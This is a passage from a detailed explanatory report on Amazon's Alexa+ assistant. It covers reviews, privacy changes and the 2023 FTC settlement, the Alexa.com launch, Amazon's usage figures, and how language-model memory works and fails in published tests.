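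She had similar trouble with her coffee machine. She had a routine that started the machine when she asked for a coffee, but on her first morning with Alexa+, the assistant replied that it couldn't make coffee. Asking for the routine by name worked, and so did telling Alexa+ to have the machine make a particular drink. The next morning, it said it could not run routines on demand. She was still struggling with the machine in September.

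Tuohy did not see Alexa+ do anything unprompted, such as unlocking a door or turning up the heating, which is one of the more worrying things a language model that controls a house could in principle do. She credited the conventional software that carries out the model's commands, and suspected that her fan and coffee problems arose in the handover between the model and that software.

Wroclawski was happier with Alexa+ in his home. His main complaint was that it took several weeks to find a motorised kitchen curtain he had added to the app, though Apple's Siri had controlled the curtain without difficulty throughout. He was comparing Alexa+ with an original Alexa that had become so unreliable in his house that he had begun moving his devices to other systems, while Tuohy had routines that worked until the upgrade. He also started three months later, and Amazon may have fixed some faults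 by then.

Other reviews were similarly mixed. According to 9to5Mac, Kevin Roose of The New York Times found that conversation was better but basic commands failed. TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* was largely favourable, though Alexa+ lost track of an old smart plug and wrongly said that it could not work with Google Home devices. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview*, written after several weeks of use, praised how Alexa+ handled complicated requests but found that it had a poor memory and left some tasks unfinished. Del Rey (2025) called it "pretty good" overall after a long and unsuccessful attempt to use Spotify. Tom's Guide quoted a writer for The Street, a financial news site, who asked about the weather and got a song by the rapper Pitbull.

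Most of these tests covered a single household, and the reviewers chose their own requests, so the results cannot give an error rate for customers in general. The same limits apply to *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, in which David Pogue, writing as pogueman, reported in 2026 that Alexa+ had got about half of 135 tasks right. But people who otherwise disagreed about the product kept running into the same faults, so one reviewer's Wi-Fi or unusual devices are unlikely to have caused them.

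### The setting that Amazon withdrew

On 28 March 2025, three days before Early Access began, Amazon removed a privacy setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". It had let some Echo devices process speech without sending the audio to Amazon's servers. Tuohy (2025), in *Amazon is ending the option to not send Echo voice recordings*, reported that only three models had it: the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. It was also available only in the United States and in English. Amazon said that less than 0.03% of its customers used it, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday.

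Even those customers' devices sent Amazon a written transcript of each command, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*. That page is a weak source because it is an AI-written summary of a podcast on which Tuohy discussed the change. The claim is plausible, though, since Alexa would have needed some form of the request to answer most questions.

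For everyone else, Echo devices already sent recordings to Amazon. Some of the coverage makes this easy to miss, including *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon* by Reid (2025), a researcher at the Australian National University, although the text explains it. "Everything you say" is also too broad, because an Echo normally waits for its wake word. Alexa+ relaxes this slightly. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, compatible devices with Alexa+ let people make further requests by default without repeating the wake word, and a light shows when the device is listening.

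Amazon told the affected customers that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Alexa+ does need the cloud, because large language models are far too big for a speaker, but that is a weaker reason for taking the setting away from people who used the original Alexa only to switch on lights. Tuohy thought that such people would have liked to see the setting on more devices. Amazon may have decided that the setting was not worth maintaining for so few customers. In its statement to the press, Amazon also mentioned concentrating on the privacy controls that customers use most.

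Amazon switched people who had used the setting to "Don't save recordings". With this option, the device sends the audio to Amazon, which deletes it after handling the request. Reid pointed out that Amazon made this option less attractive on the same day by disabling Voice ID for anyone who chose it. Voice ID tells household members apart by voice, so that each can, for example, ask about their own calendar.

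Customers can still have Amazon delete their recordings and transcripts automatically after 3 or 18 months, though this may stop Voice ID from working. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation, unless the customer deletes them sooner. They can also turn the microphones off with a button, but then they cannot talk to Alexa. Reid and Tuohy mentioned a small device from Home Assistant, an open-source smart-home project, that can process speech locally. Reid warned that it does less than an Echo and suits people who enjoy tinkering.

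### The 2023 case over children's recordings

Without the old setting, customers who did not want Amazon to keep their voice recordings had to rely on the company to delete them. Two years earlier, the US government had accused Amazon of failing to delete Alexa recordings when people asked. The Department of Justice filed the complaint on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, and the FTC announced a settlement in May 2023.

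Much of the case concerned the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, with their names, birth dates and genders, as the FTC explained in a post for businesses. The complaint described three violations of the rules under that law:

- Amazon kept children's recordings forever by default, although companies may keep such data only for as long as they reasonably need it.
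- When parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it removed the audio but kept written transcripts in other databases, linked to the child's account.
- Parents therefore did not get truthful notice of what they could have deleted.

The FTC also alleged that Amazon had used the unlawfully kept data to improve Alexa. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings are especially useful for training a speech recogniser.

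The FTC also alleged that Amazon had promised adults they could delete their voice recordings and the location data that the Alexa app collected, but kept copies of both. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered the problem with location data in early 2018, took its first corrective steps in September 2019 and did not fully fix it until early 2022. The FTC also said that, for at least a year, Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to customers' voice recordings, although many of them did not need it for their work. Amazon settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

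Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. After a customer asks it to delete voice or location data, or a parent asks it to delete a child's data, it may not use that data to create or improve any product. It had to tell users about the case and about its rules for keeping and deleting data, stop misrepresenting those rules, and set up a privacy programme for location data. It also had to delete any child's profile that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep it. The US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* describes these terms and announced that the court had approved the order. Amazon must certify its compliance every year for ten years, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Amazon settles COPPA Rule and FTC Act violations* (2023).

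The order was therefore in force when Amazon withdrew the setting in 2025. The withdrawal does not seem to have broken the order, because none of the duties the FTC listed required Amazon to let customers process speech on their own devices. But it removed the only option that had kept the audio from reaching Amazon, and the people who had chosen it were probably among those least willing to rely on a promise of deletion.

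According to Amazon's current privacy page, even after customers delete their recordings and transcripts, the company may keep records of what Alexa did for them, the products they searched for and the files they shared. It may also keep using systems that it trained on their data before they deleted it. Digital Trends reported that a technical problem at launch prevented the deletion of files that customers had uploaded for Alexa+ to analyse, and that Amazon hoped to fix it within weeks.

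## The launch of Alexa.com in January 2026

In February 2025, Amazon promised a website as one of the places where customers would use Alexa+. That autumn, Tom's Guide's *Amazon is giving away free Alexa+ early access* still described the site as coming soon, and alexa.com had only information about the product. In December, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy found a working chatbot there. Amazon had quietly opened the site to a small group of Early Access customers, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ Web App is Now Available for All Early Access Users*, and it opened the site to the rest of them on 5 January 2026.

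Amazon (2026) announced the site at CES alongside a faster Fire TV menu, new Ring security devices, Alexa+ on Samsung televisions and in BMW cars, and an update on Bee, a wearable AI device whose maker it had bought. It did not say when people outside Early Access could use Alexa.com.

### Who could use the site

Reporters disagreed about whether people needed an Amazon device to use Alexa.com. Android Authority, Engadget's *Amazon is rolling out Alexa+ for the web* and BGR's *Amazon Launches Alexa Plus For The Web* (2026) reported that they did not. But Fox News and Notebookcheck's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to the web with Alexa.com* listed a compatible Echo, Fire TV or Fire tablet among the requirements. Ulea (2026) wrote in *Alexa has entered the chat* that people had to join a waiting list or buy a new Echo.

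Each of these reports was partly right. Amazon's launch announcement named only one condition, an Amazon account with Early Access. Customers who had it could sign in on any computer, without an Echo nearby. But Amazon gave Early Access mainly to people with devices. In October 2025, according to Amazon's *Get Alexa+*, Amazon was offering it to US customers who owned or bought a compatible Echo or Fire TV, and buying a new device was the quickest way to get access. Other people could request access with an email address, as Cord Cutters News' *Alexa+ is Now Available All Customers With Early Access* also described. Amazon did not say how many of them it accepted.

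So people could probably get in without a device, but few can have done so. The lists in Fox News and Notebookcheck are nearly identical, which suggests both came from an Amazon help page for device owners. TechRadar's *Alexa+ launches on the web for everyone* has a misleading title, since the article explains that most people first had to join Early Access. The question of who could get in mattered for only a month, because in February Amazon opened a free chat version to people without Prime.

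Reports also conflicted on whether Alexa.com was available in Canada, where Alexa+ had been available since November. Thurrott and Ulea said Canadians could use the site, but iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Pushes Alexa Beyond Echo Devices With a Big Web Move* (2026) reported that the address redirected to Amazon's US site and that Amazon had not confirmed access for Canadians. More than two weeks later, Notebookcheck still described the site as limited to the United States, which is probably correct. The site did not work with children's profiles.

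### What customers found there

Customers who signed in saw a mostly empty page with a greeting ("Hello Jen, how can I help?" in Tuohy's case) and a large text box. Five menus under the box (Plan, Learn, Create, Shop and Find) offered ready-made requests, such as booking a restaurant or making a study guide for an exam. Small type warned that Alexa "may not always get it right".

Icons down the left side opened the rest of the site. The Tom's Guide launch-day review *Alexa+ on the web is surprisingly good* describes what each one did. A light bulb opened a panel of smart-home devices next to the conversation, where customers could switch on a lamp or change the thermostat. They could also watch their Ring cameras there, according to GeekWire, and Amazon suggested using the panel to unlock the door for a relative. Customers could not add or remove devices, so the site did not restore the bulk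 deletion Tuohy had missed since Amazon closed the old web page. They could create a new routine but could not see their existing ones.

Another icon opened a list of past conversations, each labeled with the device used. Customers could open a chat they had begun aloud on an Echo and continue it by typing, or start on a laptop and carry on in the kitchen. This requires Amazon's software to store each conversation with the customer's account. Recalling facts about a customer in a new conversation is harder, and Amazon executives spoke that week about improving it.

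People saw only their own chats by default, but a "Show All" switch revealed those of everyone on the account. This could embarrass a teenager who had asked the kitchen Echo something private. Customers could delete chats only one at a time.

A Files page held everything customers had uploaded or emailed to Alexa+. Amazon suggested sharing school timetables and a dog's vaccination records so that Alexa+ could add dates to the calendar and answer questions later. Gülen (2026), in *Amazon takes Alexa to the web with launch of Alexa.com*, explained that Amazon has to ask for these files because it has no set of office programs comparable to Google's, which already handle many people's email, calendars and documents. T3's *Alexa Plus finally appears online* also described this as an advantage for Google's Gemini.

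The Tom's Guide reviewer uploaded his school district's calendar and asked how many vacation days there were in January. Alexa+ counted two, New Year's Day and Martin Luther King Jr. Day, but the calendar listed both as closures, a separate category from vacation days. The difference would not have mattered to a parent who only wanted to know when the children would be at home.

The site could also generate images. It could not play music, and customers could not speak to it, although ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted speech in a browser. Amazon therefore exaggerated when it wrote that the site had "the full power of Alexa+". The site also lacked some features of other chatbots. BGR noted that it had no mode for longer reasoning, and ChannelNews' *Amazon Takes On ChatGPT and Gemini With New Web-Based AI Assistant* that customers could not build their own bots or edit a draft in a separate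 workspace.

### From a recipe link to dinner

One of Amazon's examples begins with a recipe on another company's website and ends with the user cooking it. Suppose the recipe is for pasta with walnut pesto and one of the children is allergic to nuts. Amazon has described the stages but not the software behind them, so some of the mechanics here are inferred from how such systems generally work.

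The customer pastes the link into the chat and asks for a version without nuts. Software fetches the page and places its text in the context window, and the model rewrites the recipe. It has to change the instructions as well as the ingredients. If it replaces walnuts with sunflower seeds, it also has to change any step that involves toasting the walnuts. An error at this stage could do the most harm. For example, if the recipe calls for ready-made pesto, the model may not warn that many brands contain nuts. On a computer, the customer can at least check the new version against the original in another tab.

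The customer then asks Alexa+ to save the recipe to a library. This should be more dependable than uploading a picture and hoping Alexa+ will find it again, as Daniel Wroclawski of Consumer Reports did with his mother's apple pie.

With one more request, the customer can have Alexa+ add the ingredients to a shopping list. People don't buy ingredients in recipe amounts, so "two tablespoons of olive oil" has to become a bottle, or nothing if the customer already has one. Alexa+ can also put the items into a cart at Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods, Amazon's two grocery businesses, but it has to choose a product and size for each item. The customer can correct the cart before ordering. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) identified this as the stage Amazon cares about most, since it could turn a conversation about dinner into a grocery order.

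At dinnertime, the customer asks an Echo Show in the kitchen for the recipe. Alexa+ displays it, goes through the steps and sets timers, which is more convenient than scrolling on a laptop with wet hands. Tuohy had already found this kind of help useful with her salmon tacos.

Neither Tom's Guide nor GeekWire reported following a recipe through every stage, so it is hard to know how often the whole sequence worked. The Tom's Guide reviewer asked Alexa+ what to cook with leftover cauliflower. It gave several recipes with full instructions, but no links to the sites they came from. The reviewer thought this was unfair to the people who wrote the recipes. Without links, cooks also cannot check an odd quantity against the original.

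### A keyboard, a larger screen and a new phone app

GeekWire's reviewer, who tried the site in December, found it much easier to edit a family reminder with a mouse than by voice. He changed the person responsible, the date and the time, made the reminder repeat every week, and asked Alexa to follow up until someone had done the task. A form shows every setting at once, so the user can correct only the wrong one. Clicking "weekly" also sends an exact command, which avoids the risk of a model misreading a sentence, the problem that had delayed Alexa+ for so long.

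A screen also makes long answers easier to use. People can skim a week's menus, compare the prices of five products at a glance, or copy a draft into an email, and they can do it silently in an office.

Some tasks work best on more than one device. Daniel Rausch described one in Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026). His daughter was studying for a chemistry test and wanted to learn the elements whose symbols do not match their names, such as sodium (Na). Alexa+ listed them in the browser and wrote a quiz, which she took on the kitchen Echo Show after dinner.

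The interviewer asked Rausch whether the functions missing from the site would confuse customers. He said that Amazon had begun with what its early users wanted most, and that it was fine to send people to another device for the rest. A phone was the best place to edit routines, he said, because people do it by touching and dragging, "which you just can't do in a browser". Web pages have allowed dragging for many years, so the omission probably reflected Amazon's priorities more than a technical limit. Rausch added that customers now created most routines by voice.

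Amazon released a redesigned phone app on the same day as the website. According to GeekWire, the app had an "Ask Alexa" box fixed to the bottom of the screen, suggestions, and shortcuts to favourite devices. According to iClarified's *Amazon Announces Redesigned Alexa App* (2023), Amazon had redesigned the app two years earlier to put the smart home "front and center", with the most-used devices one or two taps away.

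Amazon called the new design "agent-forward" and said it would help make Alexa+ available everywhere. There are also practical reasons to build the app around chat. A menu can cover a fixed set of functions, but not everything people might ask a language model to do. A conversation that starts on a laptop needs an obvious place to continue on a phone. And people who have used ChatGPT already know how to use a chat box.

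The change made at least one simple job harder. Tuohy had kept her shopping list in Alexa for years, and 9to5Mac's *New Alexa's issues are already making some users return to old Siri* quotes her account of using it after the redesign. The "Ask Alexa" box now appeared under the list, where she expected to type a new item. She typed "butter" and got a guide to butter. Adding it to the list took six taps and led her past a page of ads for Whole Foods groceries. She moved her list to Apple's Reminders app. The Alexa app could have avoided this problem by giving the model the context that she was looking at a shopping list.

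### What the 97% figure counts

Rausch argued at CES that Amazon could compete with ChatGPT and Gemini, partly because 97% of the devices it had ever shipped could run Alexa+.

The 97% figure is a share of units sold, not of models, as Stuff's *Amazon's Alexa+ will run on almost all devices* explained. The remaining 3% can therefore include a fairly long list of old models, such as the first Echo Dot, the first Echo Spot, two generations of the Echo Show, and older Fire TVs and tablets. Amazon also said that people had bought more than 600 million Alexa devices. If both figures cover the same devices, about 582 million could run Alexa+ and 18 million could not.

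Alexa+ works with so many devices because its language models run on Amazon's servers. Customers can therefore get it without replacing their speakers.

However, it is a poor guide to how many people might use Alexa+, because devices "ever shipped" include those that have since broken or been put away, and many homes have several. Amazon did not say how many were still in use, or how many were in the United States and Canada, where Alexa+ was available. According to Amazon's internal papers from 2024, nearly 10% of active Echo users had devices too old for the new version. Old devices should make up a smaller share of those in use than of all those ever sold, so Amazon probably made Alexa+ work on more models after 2024.

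Rausch also said that only a low single-digit percentage of customers opted out of Alexa+ after trying it. That rate would not include people who kept Alexa+ but used it less. Stuff reported that Amazon was also upgrading some Prime members without asking them, and that they had to say "Alexa, exit Alexa+" to go back. Members who did not do this would count as having stayed.

The 97% figure has little bearing on the website, because people can open ChatGPT on a laptop as easily as Alexa.com, whatever speaker they own. The devices help Amazon indirectly. Their owners already have lists, lamps and routines set up in their Alexa accounts, and can start a conversation on a laptop and continue it on a device in the kitchen. Google also had its own speakers in January 2026, but OpenAI had none.

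### What the 76% figure counts

Rausch made a much bolder claim with his second percentage, telling TechCrunch that 76% of what customers did with Alexa+ was something "no other AI can do", as Gülen reported. He gave GeekWire the same figure and mentioned controlling devices, organising family life, and tasks involving several services and screens.

Amazon did not say whether this was a share of requests, conversations or time, and the choice could greatly change the result. For example, a family might switch lights on and off twenty times in a day and have one half-hour conversation about a holiday. If only the lights count as something other AI cannot do, the share is 95% of requests but perhaps a tenth of the time. Amazon also did not say which rivals it considered or how it decided what they could do.

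Rausch's example doesn't support the claim. He described customers who photograph an old family recipe, discuss it with Alexa+ as they cook, and replace ingredients they don't have, but ChatGPT and Gemini could already read a photograph of a recipe and talk about it.

Rivals could also do much of the rest. Volvoikar (2026) reports in *Alexa.com Is Here. Should You Actually Use It Instead of ChatGPT?*, an article for the consumer-technology site Techlicious, that Google had put Gemini into its own home products. Siri had controlled Wroclawski's kitchen curtain during the weeks when Alexa+ could not find it. For bookings, people could try agents that operate websites, such as OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot Mode. Consumer Reports tested all three by asking for a table at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson. Rivals would find it hardest to copy tasks that involve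 Amazon's own products, such as placing an Amazon order inside the chat or bringing up film suggestions on a Fire TV.

The figure is easier to believe if Amazon counted tasks that no other assistant could have done for the same customer at that moment. For example, ChatGPT cannot turn off the hallway light in a house where the lamps are connected only to Alexa and every speaker is an Echo. By that standard, much of what people had always done with the original Alexa would count as impossible for any other AI. But Google could produce a similar figure for homes with its own speakers, so Amazon's figure would measure which devices people own more than what Alexa+ can do.

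Rausch was also encouraged by the other 24%, which were tasks that other assistants could handle. He took people's use of Alexa+ for these tasks as a sign that their preferences were changing. This does not follow, because the figure covers only what people did with Alexa+. Someone who asked Alexa+ one general question and then asked ChatGPT fifty would still add to the 24%.

That smaller share matters more for Alexa.com. The site had no music and only limited device control, so people would go there largely to research, write, plan and study, all of which they could already do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

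### Techlicious compares it with ChatGPT

Three days after the launch, Techlicious published a comparison in which Sean Captain, a colleague of Volvoikar's who had Early Access, gave the same requests to Alexa.com and ChatGPT.

| Request | Alexa.com | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about philip of macedon" | Detailed, well-organised summary with sources | Equally good |
| Summarise the transcript of an interview | Good summary | Good summary |
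| Draw a realistic cartoon of a woman working on a laptop in a café | Good wide image, but would not redo it as a square | Good square image; came close to a wide one when he asked |
| "I'm looking for electric radiators" | Useful suggestions, all from Amazon, which he could order in the chat | Useful suggestions with links to Walmart, Target, Wayfair, Temu and eBay, but not Amazon |
| "I'm planning a trip to istanbul", then a request for flights | Good travel tips, but no flights; suggested sites such as Google Flights | Good travel tips, and current flight offers through Expedia |

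The two were about equal at answering questions and summarising. This was a respectable result for a new site, though both tasks were easy for chatbots by 2026.

The results for radiators reflect each company's business. Alexa+ confirmed to Captain that it could search only Amazon. That is convenient for someone who already shops there, but it cannot show whether another shop sells the same radiator for less. ChatGPT covered more shops but left out Amazon, the largest online one, even though it told Captain that it could include it. A careful shopper would have needed both assistants to compare Amazon's prices with those of other shops.

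The flight search is more surprising, because Gülen and iPhone in Canada listed Expedia among the services that worked with Alexa+ that week. The connection may not have been ready or may not have covered flights. ChatGPT reached Expedia through one of the dozens of apps that OpenAI had recently added.

Techlicious reported one test by one person, so the small difference in image shapes does not mean much. The restriction to Amazon's shop is better evidence, since Amazon presumably designed the site that way and another tester would have encountered it too.

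GeekWire's reviewer saw habit as a bigger obstacle than any missing feature. He wrote that using Alexa with a mouse and keyboard gave him a "sense of liberation", and he wondered how much further ahead Amazon might have been if it had offered this long before. But three years after ChatGPT's release, he already used Gemini, NotebookLM, Claude and Perplexity for work, and could hardly imagine starting a chat on Alexa.com instead. He expected to use it for his family, who already relied on Alexa at home.

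## Amazon's plan to give Alexa a better memory

At CES, Amazon's executives pitched Alexa to people who already used ChatGPT by saying it would remember more about them. Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, told CNN that the company wanted to make products that use context from its devices and services rather than race to build the most advanced AI model. Eadicicco reported in *Amazon’s big plan to beat ChatGPT* that Panay expected Alexa's memory and its ability to carry out tasks to set it apart.

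The plan suits Amazon. Other companies can also build products on Claude, which Alexa+ partly depends on, but they can't buy a family's Alexa account with its lists, bookings and years of requests. However, people had been telling ChatGPT about their work, health and holidays for three years by then, so OpenAI also had a good deal of context about its users.

### A dog harness and a family dinner

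Panay gave CNN two examples. In the first, he told Alexa that he needed a new harness for his dog, took the dog for a walk, and found a choice of harnesses on his Echo Show when he got home. This is convenient, but it takes very little memory. Alexa had to remember one request during the walk, search for products and show the results on the right screen. The only older fact it would have needed was the dog's size.

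In the second, more demanding example, Panay's family could not agree on a restaurant, so he asked Alexa for the top five places they had wanted to eat the last time they were looking. Alexa pointed out which of the five they had already visited, suggested similar places and offered to book a table.

He had told a slightly different story a month earlier, according to *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025). In that version, his youngest daughter had suggested a few restaurants she had not yet tried, and he asked Alexa to remind the family which ones she had suggested. One was a sushi restaurant, which she enjoyed. Both stories come from the executive in charge of the product, and neither shows how often Alexa gets such questions wrong.

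Daniel Rausch talked about taking Alexa outside the home. Amazon had bought Bee, a start-up whose wristband records conversations and turns them into transcripts, summaries and reminders. Rausch told CNN that Amazon planned to bring these abilities "in concert" with Alexa. Eadicicco wore a Bee for a day, and it made a to-do list from her recordings and other information she had let it use, including her location and her iPhone's Reminders app. Amazon gave few details of the plan and declined to explain when GeekWire asked about connecting Bee to Alexa.

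### How a language model gets a memory

A language model keeps nothing between replies, so a chatbot's software sends it the earlier messages each time. The software could also send every past conversation with the customer, but the text would soon become very long. A household that exchanges 4,000 tokens a day with an assistant would produce almost 1.5 million in a year. Even if the context window could hold all of that, the model would answer more slowly and each answer would cost more. Irrelevant text can also make a model less accurate, as Amazon's engineers had found.

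Developers therefore usually store a small part of what people say and bring back an even smaller part when it seems useful. This takes four steps.

The software first selects what to keep, often by prompting a language model to list the lasting facts in a conversation. If a parent says, "We have to leave by six, and Nora can't eat peanuts," the departure time is useless the next day, but the allergy could matter for years. The model has to tell the two apart without any information about what people will ask later.

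Next, the software stores each fact, ideally with the date, the speaker and the person it concerns. It also needs a way to handle new facts that conflict with old ones. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Mem0*, a paper on the memory software their company sells. Their system finds the stored facts most similar to the new one and gives them to a language model, which chooses whether to add the new fact, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. A wrong choice can be worse than forgetting, because it may replace a correct fact with a mistaken one.

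The third step is to find the facts that bear on a new request. Searching for shared words would miss many of them. "Where should we eat?" has no important word in common with "Nora wants to try the sushi bar." Software can instead search by meaning, using a model that turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Its developers train the model to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of how closely two vectors, a and b, point the same way is their cosine similarity:

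cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top part is the sum of each number in a multiplied by the number in the same position in b. |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Real vectors often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. Suppose the request "Where should we eat?" becomes (2, 1, 2), and the system has stored three facts:

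| Stored fact | Vector | Calculation | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nora wants to try the sushi bar" | (2, 2, 1) | (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) | 0.89 |
| "Nora has gone off sushi" | (2, 3, 6) | (4 + 3 + 12) / (3 × 7) | 0.90 |
| "The dog takes a medium harness" | (1, 2, −2) | (2 + 2 − 4) / (3 × 3) | 0 |

The search correctly ignores the harness. But it gives almost the same score to the two contradictory facts about sushi, because both are about Nora and a kind of restaurant. Cosine similarity measures whether a fact is on the right subject but can't show which fact is newer or true, so the software needs dates, or has to remove the old fact when the new one arrives.

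Finally, the software inserts the best matches into the context window along with the request. The model has access only to those matches, so if the search missed a fact, it will answer as though nobody had mentioned it. This may be what happened when Alexa+ denied having talked about salmon tacos with The Verge's reviewer that day.

An allergy is too important for an assistant to rely on search to recall it. "Nora can't eat peanuts" might score poorly as a match for "Find me a quick noodle recipe", so a careful developer would keep a short profile of such facts and include it with every request. A long profile would bring back the problem of irrelevant text.

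### What Amazon has disclosed about Alexa's memory

Amazon has described what Alexa+ remembers in much more detail than the software that remembers it. Its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* and other help pages cover at least four kinds of information.

The simplest kind of memory is a note that a customer deliberately creates with a feature called Remember This. Someone can say "Remember my friend's birthday" and later ask what Alexa remembers about it. According to Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+*, customers can create an unlimited number of notes. To correct one, the customer first asks about it ("What is my son's shoe size?") and then tells Alexa the new value. Having the customer make the correction is safer than relying on a model to infer whether a new remark replaces an old one.

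Alexa+ can also learn preferences that nobody asked it to save. Amazon says that if a customer talks about liking Thai food, Alexa "may remember that preference" and use it when the customer asks for restaurants. In another example, a customer corrects Alexa once for playing the wrong song called "Hello", and it then remembers whether they mean Adele's or Lionel Richie's.

A third kind is the content of past conversations. Alexa groups related requests into a single chat, so several questions about Paris may end up together. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* states that Alexa can remember details of earlier conversations "when specifically asked". This suggests that Alexa+ uses learned preferences automatically but searches old chats only when a customer refers to them. This would save time on simple requests, but Amazon has not confirmed that Alexa+ works this way.

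The fourth kind comes from files and linked accounts. When a customer shares a file, Amazon's software extracts the text or describes any images, and stores the result with the file. Alexa+ can then use the information even if the customer does not mention the file. In Amazon's example, a question about Italian food might bring up a meatball recipe the customer shared earlier. For linked email accounts, Amazon stores details such as contacts and upcoming events.

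These descriptions fit the four general steps, and the meatball example looks very much like search by meaning. But Amazon has not said whether it uses cosine similarity, how it decides which remarks to keep, how long a learned preference lasts, or what happens if a preference from a chat contradicts a note.

### What the restaurant question requires

To answer Panay's question, "Which five places did we want to go to last time?", Alexa needs a stored list of restaurants, a record that the family wanted to visit them, and the date of the conversation. Searching by meaning would find every old conversation about eating out, so the software must then sort them by date to identify the most recent one.

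The family also needs to have had that conversation with Alexa. Gerut described the feature as "ambient listening", but an Echo normally waits for its wake word. If Panay's children had argued about restaurants without addressing Alexa, it should have had nothing to remember. They could have asked it to note their suggestions or look up each place. Amazon acknowledges, however, that when Alexa+ is listening for a follow-up, it can mistake talk between people in the room for a request.

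Alexa then told Panay which of the five the family had already visited. That information must have come from somewhere else. Alexa might have booked the table or found the dinner in a linked calendar, or someone in the family might have mentioned it. Alexa would probably have no record of a restaurant they had walked into without a booking. A well-designed assistant would therefore say "I have no record of you going there" rather than "You haven't been there".

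In the version where the daughter makes suggestions, Alexa also has to identify who made each one. It can recognise people's voices if they have set up voice IDs, or someone can name her, as in "Nora wants to try the sushi bar." Otherwise, it may store her suggestion as the whole family's or as her father's.

The facts Alexa remembers can be outdated, wrong or about the wrong person, and each of these problems affects dinner differently. Suppose the daughter went to the sushi bar with a friend in November and disliked it, but in December Alexa recommends it as somewhere she wants to try. This is a small mistake, because she is there to object. Recommending a restaurant that has closed is also a small mistake, provided that Alexa checks for a table before the family leaves.

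Wrong facts are harder to notice. Alexa may mishear a name, take a joke seriously or store a restaurant that someone mentioned only to rule it out. The family asked because they probably don't remember the exact list themselves, so they may not catch the mistake. One error can also lead to others. If Alexa recommends restaurants similar to one that nobody liked, all the recommendations will be poor, and it may then record the family's interest in those as well.

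Alexa can do harm if it attaches a fact to the wrong person. For example, if it records a son's peanut allergy as his sister's, it may filter her recommendations unnecessarily and leave his unfiltered. Asking "Is anyone with an allergy coming tonight?" would take only a few seconds.

### How memory fails in tests

Amazon has not published test results for Alexa+'s memory, but researchers have tested other systems. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a study partly by Amazon staff, tested models on 3,000 pairs of a user preference and a later question whose answer should take that preference into account. For example, a user might say that they hate flying and later ask how to get from Chicago to Denver. The researchers put unrelated conversation between the two. Without special instructions, most of the models respected the preference less than 10% of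 the time after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens.

The preference was still in the context window, so the system did not need to retrieve it, but the model did not apply it to the new question. Reminding the model to consider the user's preferences helped considerably. Inserting the right memory is therefore not always enough, and the software may also have to tell the model to use it.

Assistants can also fail when storing or finding facts. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 questions to test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining facts from several conversations, reasoning about dates, noticing that a fact has changed, and admitting that the user never mentioned something. The answers are scattered through chat histories of about 115,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant conversations, but 61% when given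 the whole history.

The same researchers also tested ChatGPT's memory, using 97 questions and much shorter histories. They held the conversations with ChatGPT one after another and then asked the questions. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, got about 58% right, while GPT-4o got about 92% right when it could read the entire history at once. The lower score therefore came mainly from what the memory system had kept. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as conversations accumulated.

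Models also struggle to keep up with people's changing tastes. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 180 simulated users, each with up to 60 conversations during which their preferences changed. A model had to choose which of four replies best suited the user's current situation. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, chose correctly about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

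Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) tested this conflict more explicitly in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They gave memory systems long lists of facts in which later entries contradicted earlier ones, and told them to trust the later ones. On questions that required combining several of these facts, accuracy was below 10%. Panay's question is similar, since Alexa has to combine an old wish list with later visits.

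A developer could avoid most storage errors by giving the model the full conversation history, but the model would answer more slowly. Chhikara and colleagues measured this on *LoCoMo*, a collection of ten long conversations of about 26,000 tokens each. A model with the full conversation answered about 73% of the questions correctly, compared with about 67% for their own Mem0 software and about 53% for OpenAI's memory feature. But the slowest 5% of answers took at least 17 seconds with the full conversation, compared with 1.4 seconds for Mem0. The researchers were testing their own product against a competitor's, so the comparison with OpenAI deserves some caution. The trade-off between speed and accuracy is less suspect, since their product was less accurate than the simpler method. This trade-off matters especially for Alexa, because people will wait longer for a typed answer than for a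 reply from a speaker.

All these scores come from models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better. The tests also used clean, typed text with one person on each side. Alexa has to handle speech that it may transcribe wrongly and several people sharing one account, and both should make remembering harder.

### What Amazon had delivered by December 2026

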